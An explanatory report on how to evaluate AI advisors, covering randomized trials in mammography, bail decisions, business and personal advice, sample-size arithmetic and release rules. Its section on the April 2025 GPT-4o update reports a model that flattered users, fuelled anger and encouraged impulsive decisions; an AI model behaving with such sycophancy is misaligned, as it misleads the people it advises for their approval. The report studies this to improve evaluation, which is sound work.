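A hospital may refuse to join a trial if it might never get the new system. In a staggered rollout, every site starts without the advice and eventually gets it, each on a different date and ideally in random order. The Colorado trial of a septic-shock alert staggered its dates this way. Because cases with advice then tend to come later than cases without it, the analysis has to separate the effect of the advice from other changes over the year, such as a bad flu season.

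Researchers compare everyone assigned to the advice with everyone assigned to go without, whether or not each person used it. If they dropped the doctors who ignored the alerts, they would be comparing attentive doctors with all doctors and would lose the benefit of randomizing.

Investigators also have to fix the aim of the trial in advance. A superiority trial tests whether the advice improves results. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it makes them worse by more than a stated margin, which is a sensible aim if the advice saves money or labour. Contamination and ignored advice make the two arms more alike, which can hide a real benefit in a superiority trial or help a harmful system pass a non-inferiority trial.

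### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could eliminate much of this work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomized 105,934 women at four Swedish sites. In one arm, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, the software Transpara first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

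*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three main reports. With the software, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other arm. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These are the cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards, and they are often more aggressive.

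| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity (share found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report that the rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18. The team had set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, and the top of the range is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening counted as non-inferior. The range also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The press release on ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless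 presents a 12% reduction as a finding.

The totals are harder to interpret. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each arm, yet the AI arm has 65 more diagnoses. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI arm, but only 11 fewer appeared there over the next two years. Some of the remaining 65 would presumably have appeared later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she did not need.

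A harmless cancer found at screening raises sensitivity as much as a dangerous one, so the higher sensitivity doesn't show how many of the cancers found were dangerous. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI arm's sensitivity to 273 out of 355, or 77%. Sánchez notes that none of the three reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. MASAI is strong evidence that the software saves radiologists' time without a large rise in missed cancers, and weaker evidence that it saves lives.

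The result also depends on how the radiologists used the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review, compares MASAI with two nonrandomized studies. The first replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found about 4% more cancers. The second, in Korea, gave AI to radiologists who were already reading alone and found about 14% more. The review calculates a combined figure for all three studies but advises readers not to use it, because the studies addressed different questions.

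### Risk scores for judges

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of bail advice in its courts. Soon after an arrest, a court official decides whether to release the person on a signature, with nothing to pay, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

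*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the official and the lawyers on both sides saw the assessment in a randomly selected half of hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The researchers then allowed two years for follow-up.

The advice changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the official released 45% on a signature with the assessment and 58% without it. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it, and the researchers found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

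Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people very well, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often. Bail also seems to have had little effect on behaviour, as they estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If that is right, even perfect advice could have changed the result for only about one person in 20. A test on old records would not have revealed bail's small effect, because it measures how well the scores predict behaviour but not how bail changes it.

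Perhaps the advice at least made the decisions more accurate. That is hard to check, because nobody knows how a person who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that randomization gets around part of the problem. Both arms should contain the same proportion of people who would behave well if released on a signature. If officials with the advice release 15 fewer of those people per 1,000, they must have imposed bail on 15 more of them. So:

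Change in error rate = change in share released who misbehave − change in share released who behave

Suppose the advice leads officials to release 20 fewer people per 1,000, and 5 of those 20 would have misbehaved. Officials avoid 5 errors but make 15 new ones by detaining people who would not have misbehaved. Their decisions are less accurate, with 10 more errors per 1,000, even though they released fewer people who misbehaved.

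Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the advice and 69.9% without it, but the error rate did not change significantly. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved without it.

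The same judge decided cases in both arms, so seeing the assessment in half of the cases may have led the judge to weigh the same facts in the other half. This contamination would make the advice look less influential than it was. Still, the result is consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, which concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

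The county ended randomization four years before the final report came out. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 the court would receive the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody.

### Business advice in Kenya

Breast screening and bail hearings each involve one narrow decision. A chatbot that advises on any topic is harder to test, because users choose the questions and decide which answers to act on.

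Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half got a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide. Earlier research suggested that few people read such guides, but providing one meant that both groups received something. If gratitude led owners to exaggerate their profits in the surveys, it should have affected both groups.

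On average, the mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit (0.05 standard deviations, with a range of −0.06 to 0.16). The researchers had planned in advance to look separately at owners who were doing better or worse than the median before the trial. The stronger businesses did about 15% better with the mentor, and the weaker ones did nearly 10% worse. The evidence for the loss is firmer, because the range for the gain just includes zero.

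If the trial had reported only the average effect, readers would have concluded that the mentor was harmless and missed a loss among the owners least able to afford one.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* reports that owners received nearly two dozen suggestions on average and that both groups appeared to act on some. The reason the results split is less certain. In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues proposed that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the split to which suggestions the owners chose to follow. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers write that weaker owners tended to follow generic tips such as cutting prices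 or buying advertising, while one stronger owner began selling cold drinks to people waiting at a car wash. This explanation is plausible, but randomization doesn't support it directly, because the trial randomized who got the mentor, not which tips they followed.

### Personal advice in Britain

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested advice about health, careers and relationships. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups. In eight groups, people spent 20 minutes discussing a personal issue with GPT-4o. The instructions to the model varied in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete advice, and whether they included the person's details. The ninth group talked to the same model about hobbies.

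Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, where the model also made suggestions. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not much more careful when more was at stake, and 62% of those with the most severe problems reported following the advice. But people don't follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

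The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation, but the difference was gone by the follow-up.

The trial also shows why researchers compare everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they followed the advice. In the advice groups, people who followed the advice reported a larger improvement in well-being than those who did not. The same pattern appeared in the hobby group, where it was if anything stronger, so the difference is not good evidence that the advice helped. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

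Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the advice was better than no conversation. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice. The trial also tested GPT-4o with an extra filter that replaced replies it flagged as harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

### The GPT-4o update

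Randomization makes a comparison fair, but researchers can still measure the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Before the release, the company ran an A/B test, a form of randomized trial, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Users seemed to prefer the update, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead.

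The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. On 2 May, the company said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and that none of its release tests had specifically tracked sycophancy.

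Users probably did like the update, as the A/B test indicated. People like flattery, so their approval was no evidence that the advice was good for them, and a larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident. How often people follow the advice is not a safe measure either. Luettgau and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model flattered them more. A chatbot trial therefore needs at least one measure of what happened to users afterwards, and a check for the harms that a pleasing answer could cause.

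### Should trials be compulsory?

In *AI in Drug Development*, Khozin argues that AI systems that affect clinical decisions or patient outcomes should meet the same standard as drugs, which usually means a randomized trial. Bolder claims for a system should require more thorough trials. Opponents reply that trials are too slow and expensive, and that the software will have changed before the results arrive. Some of them propose adaptive or continuous trials instead, and Khozin also recommends adaptive trials.

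The trials above support Khozin's main point. No accuracy test would have revealed that bail decisions barely affected behaviour in Dane County, or that a business mentor could hurt struggling shops. But one trial of an advisor justifies less than one trial of a drug, because a pill contains the same chemical in every hospital, while the effect of advice depends on who reads it and what they do next. A general chatbot also gives advice on thousands of subjects, and nobody can run a trial the size of MASAI for each.

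Trials vary a great deal in how long they take, mostly because some outcomes take longer to appear.

| Trial | Size | Comparison | Wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 105,934 women | Two radiologists without AI | Two years |
| Dane County | 1,891 cases in the interim data | No risk assessment | Two years |
| Business mentor | 640 owners | Business guide | About two and a half months |
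| Personal advice | 2,302 adults | Chat about hobbies | Two to three weeks |
| Scout | 200 cases | Ordinary records software | None |

The quickest trial to produce a result tested Scout, a language model that searches patients' records. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants completed realistic tasks with and without it. They finished 37.6% faster with Scout, and their work was no less accurate, within the trial's margin. Speed and accuracy are process endpoints, so the trial doesn't show whether patients did any better. MASAI's main outcome took almost five years to report, but a first safety analysis of 80,033 women was published in 2023, about two years after the trial began.

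Trials also vary in cost. Columbia Business School quotes an estimate that the Kenyan mentor, once built, cost only a few dollars per participant to run, excluding the surveys. For a company that already runs A/B tests, assigning users at random costs very little, but following them long enough to learn whether the advice helped is expensive.

The objection about new versions is partly right. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and hospitals could use version 2.1 from December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 past mammograms from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 1.7 gave it to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%.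 The newer version gave higher scores to 23 interval cancers and lower scores to 24.

The new version ranked cancers at least as well overall, which gives some reason to expect that the trial's result still holds. But it also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. Larsen and colleagues caution that its effect on false alarms in practice is unknown. A test on old records can support applying a trial's result to a similar version, but it is less convincing the more the software has changed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now far behind the best models, so the sizes of the effects in the Kenyan and British trials may not hold today. Even if newer models make better suggestions, they may still do little for an owner who picks the wrong ones.

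An adaptive trial follows rules, written in advance, for changing the trial as results come in. It might drop a version that does badly, add a new one or stop early. A continuous trial keeps randomizing, so each new version gets its own comparison. Both designs handle changing software better than a trial that lets the vendor update the product halfway through. Suppose 10% of patients have complications without the advice, 8% with the first version and 11% with the second. If 60% of the advice arm gets the first version and 40% the second, the arm's overall complication rate is 9.2%. The advice would appear to help, even though the second version, the one now on sale, was doing harm. Randomizing patients between the two versions at the same time would reveal the difference, given enough patients.

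These designs need careful statistics. A team that checks its data five times and stops at the first apparently significant result raises its chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%, unless it sets a stricter threshold for each check. Counting two years of interval cancers also takes at least two years, so a trial that adapts every week has to rely on a faster measure, such as users' ratings. A system that automatically moved people to whichever version they rated higher would have given more of them the sycophantic GPT-4o.

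## How many cases are enough: rare harms, stakes and the cost of waiting

How much a clean record proves depends mainly on the number of cases in it, and even the largest of these trials could miss a rare harm. MASAI's AI arm contained 53,043 women. If the software seriously harmed one woman in 50,000, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that it seriously harmed nobody in that arm.

### The rule of three

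Suppose an advisor causes serious harm in a share *p* of cases. The chance that one case passes without harm is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent cases all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand named this the rule of three in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

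| Cases without harm | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harms per million decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10 |

The first row matches a threshold in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals. For a clinic that makes 500 decisions a year, a 1.2% harm rate would mean six harms. A national service making a million decisions would cause 12,000 at the same rate, so it needs much stronger evidence.

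Only cases in which the harm could have happened count towards *n*. If an alert misses no sepsis in 1,000 patients, but only 50 of them had sepsis, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 6%.

Drug regulators have long accepted that they will not find the rarest harms before approval. *Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline from ICH, covers drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions. ICH expects about 1,500 people to have taken such a drug before approval, and does not expect developers to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

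A test that searches for failures can provide more evidence with fewer cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines tests in which people try to make a language model produce something harmful. A model that does so once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on a standard set of 520 prompts. Now suppose a skilled team's full campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that fails to break a model is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list that produce no harmful answers. But the developer has to know those two percentages, and measuring the first requires running the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe, which few laboratories report doing.

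### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), is the classic statement of the problem. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

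That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. To show with reasonable reliability that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. For injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, it would need 161 million miles. The human death rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the cars' safety before release, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence arrives.

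Robotaxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, have driven 271 million miles without a human driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An independent study of about 50 million of the company's miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (described in TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

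The evidence on injuries is now strong, partly because the difference is so large, but the evidence on deaths is still weak. Human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, far too few for a precise comparison. Waymo could not have collected this much evidence without first putting its cars on the road.

### Detecting a small benefit

A clean record doesn't show that advice helps anyone. That takes a comparison between two groups, and if failures are rare, both groups have to be large. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (called 80% power) and a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of people they need in each arm is then

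*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the advice. If the advice cuts failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives 7.85 × 0.0344 ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 people per arm. If it cuts them only to 1.8%, the trial needs about 73,000 per arm.

These figures assume that each patient adds independent information. When a trial randomizes clinicians instead of patients, the researchers must multiply the sample by

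1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician, and *ρ* measures how alike the results of a clinician's patients are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even a small *ρ* matters when *m* is large. With 90 patients per clinician and a *ρ* of 0.01, the factor is 1.89, and the trial to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% needs about 20,400 people per arm.

Those assumptions are close to the figures from a real trial. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients of 103 Kenyan clinicians, about 94 each. ReachMD puts the treatment failure rate at about 2%. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, detecting a modest improvement in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

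### A rule for release

Few organisations can run a trial of that size, so somebody has to decide with less evidence than they would like. A simple rule is to release the advisor if

*B* > *U* × *H*

where *B* is the expected benefit per decision compared with present practice, *U* is the upper bound on the harm rate, and *H* is the loss from each harm, in the same units as *B*. With a clean record, *U* is 3 ÷ *n*, so the rule requires more than 3*H* ÷ *B* clean cases. If a decision saves $100 on average and a harm costs $200,000, that is 6,000 cases. Severe harms raise the number. So does good present practice, because it leaves the advisor less to improve.

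Using the upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue against this kind of caution in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. One of their examples compares two contrast agents, which make organs show up better on scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives the new agent an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk, so a cautious hospital would keep the old agent. But there was no particular reason to expect the new one to be so dangerous. When they began by assuming that its risk was probably similar to the old one's, the upper bound fell to 0.11% and the expected risk to 0.022%.

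Pessimism about a test's error rate can even backfire. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Assuming the highest plausible rate of false alarms lowered her estimated chance of being ill from about 5% to under 2%.

This approach works well for a drug when similar drugs have already been studied. A new kind of AI advisor has no such history, and its developer, who knows the most about it, benefits from an optimistic starting assumption. A regulator therefore has good reason to keep using the upper bound to decide on release, and to use the fuller calculation to judge whether more data would be worth the wait.

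### The value of waiting

The number of people exposed cancels out of the simple rule, since both benefit and harm grow with it. It does affect whether to run another study first. Suppose the study would show correctly whether the advisor is better or worse than present practice. Waiting is then worthwhile if

*q* × *L* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *G* × *D* + *C*

The left side is the harm that waiting avoids. It multiplies the chance *q* that the advisor is worse, the net loss *L* per decision if it is, and the number of decisions *M* made before anybody would notice and stop it. The right side is the cost of waiting. It multiplies the chance that the advisor is better, its gain *G* per decision if it is, and the number of decisions *D* made during the study, then adds the cost *C* of the study.

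If staff can spot and undo an error quickly, *L* and *M* are small and there is less reason to wait. If present practice is poor, *G* is large and delay forgoes a large benefit. More users increase *M* and *D* but barely change *C*, so a study that one clinic could never justify may be easy for a national service to justify. ICH applies some of the same logic to drugs, asking for more safety data if the benefit is small or uncertain, or if many healthy people will take the drug so that a few can benefit.

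In the following invented case, delay would do more harm than error. A phone service would tell parents in villages without a clinic whether a feverish child needs to go to hospital, and 5,000 families a month would use it. Its organisers estimate an 80% chance that it prevents two deaths per 1,000 children and a 20% chance that it causes two by wrongly reassuring parents. Another study would take a year, while monitoring after release would reveal any harm within three months.

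- Deaths that waiting fails to prevent: 0.8 × 0.002 × 60,000 = 96
- Deaths that waiting avoids: 0.2 × 0.002 × 15,000 = 6

Waiting would be the better choice only if harm went unnoticed for at least four years. Yet the simple rule would have blocked release even after a pilot in which none of 1,000 children were harmed, because the upper bound on harm (three deaths per 1,000) exceeds the benefit (two per 1,000). Kalra and Paddock warn of the same mistake with self-driving cars, because failing to identify a safer car in testing prolongs the risks of human driving.

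Suppose a clinic with good skin specialists is considering an advisor that says which moles need no biopsy. It would clear 1,000 moles a month. Each skipped biopsy saves $100, and each missed melanoma costs $200,000, including the harm to the patient. The advisor has made no mistakes on 250 past cases, but one that wrongly clears one mole in 200 would pass that test 29% of the time and cause a net loss of $900 per mole. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the advisor is this bad, and that missed melanomas take two years to be discovered. The clinic could first run the advisor for six months without acting on its advice.

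- Savings lost by waiting: 0.9 × $100 × 6,000 = $540,000
- Loss avoided by waiting: 0.1 × $900 × 24,000 = $2,160,000

The clinic should wait if the study costs less than about $1.6 million. Waiting also produces better evidence here, because while doctors still biopsy every mole, each result checks the advisor's answer. If they skip biopsies on its advice, they won't find its mistakes until a patient falls ill.

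### Acceptance by confidence bound

Some developers build a statistical threshold into the system. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A small language model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The model then rates whether it collected enough evidence for a diagnosis, without access to the one it proposed. The system can automatically accept the diagnosis in the better-rated half of cases and send the rest to a clinician.

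The system may accept the model's answers without clinician review only after passing a test on local cases, typically 300. Among the half it would accept, the 95% lower confidence bound on accuracy must be at least 95%. With 150 accepted cases, that allows three errors (98% correct, with a lower bound of 95.1%) but not four. If the model fails, the system repeats the test using the consensus of five separate consultations per case. If that also fails, a clinician reviews every case.

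Qiu and colleagues simulated this procedure 200 times on each of several sets of records. For seven common acute conditions, the single consultation passed 98% of the time. For acute abdominal pain, the system usually needed five consultations. On a mixed set of cases from many specialties, it never passed, even with larger models and a target of 90%. The system was wrongly approved in at most 3.5% of simulations, passing the local test and then missing the target on the remaining cases.

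The threshold is modest, however. At 95% accuracy, a million automatic acceptances would include 50,000 wrong diagnoses. Raising the target to 98% would allow no errors in 150 cases. With that target and 300 local cases, the system sent every case to clinicians in more than 85% of simulations.

Testers can also use the results to decide when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method in which testers feed the system random inputs until the upper bound on the chance of a failure they have not seen before drops below a chosen level. The bound remains valid however often they check it, which avoids the false positives that come from repeatedly checking an ordinary trial. But each input must be drawn independently from the same source.

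### Errors that every copy shares

Independence is the weakest assumption in all these calculations. Two copies of a model tend to be wrong about the same patients, whereas two doctors who each have a 1% error rate will often be wrong about different ones. When Qiu and colleagues removed the scans from the records of liver cancer patients, the model repeated some of its wrong diagnoses in all five runs, so even a unanimous consensus was sometimes wrong. In the clustering formula, identical answers mean a *ρ* of 1, so five runs on each of 300 cases count as only 300 cases.

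Shared errors also change what can happen after release. Suppose an advisor's average harm rate is 1 in 100,000. If the harms are independent, a million decisions will cause about ten harms, and almost certainly fewer than 25. But the same average could come from a 1% chance that the model has a hidden fault that harms one user in 1,000. A million decisions would then cause either no harms or about a thousand. A faulty model would get through 300 test cases without causing harm 74% of the time.

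A larger test helps only if it includes whatever triggers the fault. The kidney model at SickKids failed on live images because they were in a different file format, so testing it on more past images in the old format would not have revealed the problem. As Kaur points out, finding no harm on one mix of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate for another mix unless there is some reason to think the mixes are alike.

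A more varied set of cases can therefore be better evidence than a larger one. Suppose results within a hospital are only slightly correlated (*ρ* = 0.01). As evidence about hospitals in general, 10,000 cases from a single hospital are then worth about 99 independent cases under the clustering formula, while 100 cases from each of 100 hospitals are worth about 5,000.

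## Which kinds of evidence predicted results in use

A large, varied set of cases is good evidence only if the study resembles the way people will use the system. Predictive validity measures how well results in one evidence tier predict results in use. For example, an entrance exam has high predictive validity if the applicants who score best later do best in the course.

Ideally, researchers would put perhaps 50 AI advisors through a test on past cases, a silent run and a randomized trial. Hospitals would then use all 50, including those that did badly, and follow patients for a year. If the advisors that scored best on past cases also helped patients most, that would show that tests on past cases predict results in use well.

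Nobody can test directly which kinds of evidence predict results in use, because hospitals would rightly refuse to release the systems that had failed earlier tests. Most systems also have results from no more than one or two tiers of evidence. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* cites a 2026 review of 4,667 medical AI studies, of which 88.2% were preclinical and 2.4% were randomized trials. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, another review, found external or multicentre validation in 5.5% of its records and randomized evaluation in 5.8%. One exception is LumineticsCore, which reads photographs of the retina. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists a randomized trial, validation in several countries and evidence from after release for it. For several of its competitors, the best evidence is a retrospective study.

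Comparing accuracy with trial results across different systems gives a rough indication of whether accuracy predicts benefit. *Beyond the algorithm* cites a review of 86 randomized trials of medical AI from 2018 to 2023, in which nearly half of the systems did not improve patient outcomes despite good technical performance. Good accuracy was therefore a poor guide to benefit among systems that reached a trial.

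### AI Consult before the trial

The fullest record is for AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

In the first version, released in February 2024, the clinician pressed a button to get comments on visit notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early audit in which Penda's own quality team examined 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later review in which a panel of doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The panel found that 99% of the replies agreed with local guidelines,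 but 115 (7.8%) contained harmful advice. It rated about a third of those 115 as major safety concerns.

If the true rate of harmful advice was 7.8%, the audit, with 99 usable cases, would have had only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding none. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, although they may also have seen different kinds of replies. The result of an expert review therefore depends a good deal on who does it.

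Clinicians put at least part of the harmful advice into their final notes in 67 of the 115 cases. But the tool reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases. Agweyu and colleagues found no patient harmed by the advice.

Clinicians had used the first version in only 47% of visits during those three months. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a second version that ran automatically whenever a clinician finished part of the record, such as the diagnosis. It showed a green tick if it found no problem. Otherwise it showed either a yellow bell, which the clinician could ignore, or a red warning, which the clinician had to acknowledge before going on.

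### The study of 39,849 visits

Korom and colleagues, who worked for Penda and OpenAI, studied the second version from 30 January to 18 April 2025 with funding from OpenAI. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to get the tool, so the design was close to a randomized trial, though they call it a quality improvement study. After some departures, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not.

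AI Consult ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could count the warnings those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning. After Penda began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues, that share fell to 20% in their group and stayed at 40% in the other.

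OpenAI selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to judge errors. They read the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. For visits in the seven weeks after coaching began, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in those with AI Consult than in those without it. In the first month, treatment errors had been only 4% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

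These ratings have two weaknesses. When two doctors read the same notes, their agreement on whether there was an error was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study, and a fuller note can make the same care look better.

About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain this difference, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' behaviour was a doubtful measure of quality. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the treatment they wanted.

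### The randomized trial

Four days after that study ended, a trial of AI Consult began at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom were randomly assigned the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

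The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. Its uncertainty range of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

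The raw and adjusted results probably point in different directions because the two groups attended different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for instance because their patients are sicker, this imbalance distorts the totals. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

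| | Failures at clinic A | Failures at clinic B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) |
| Without the tool | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) |

The tool does better at both clinics but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The model estimated better results with the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it is still compatible with no effect.

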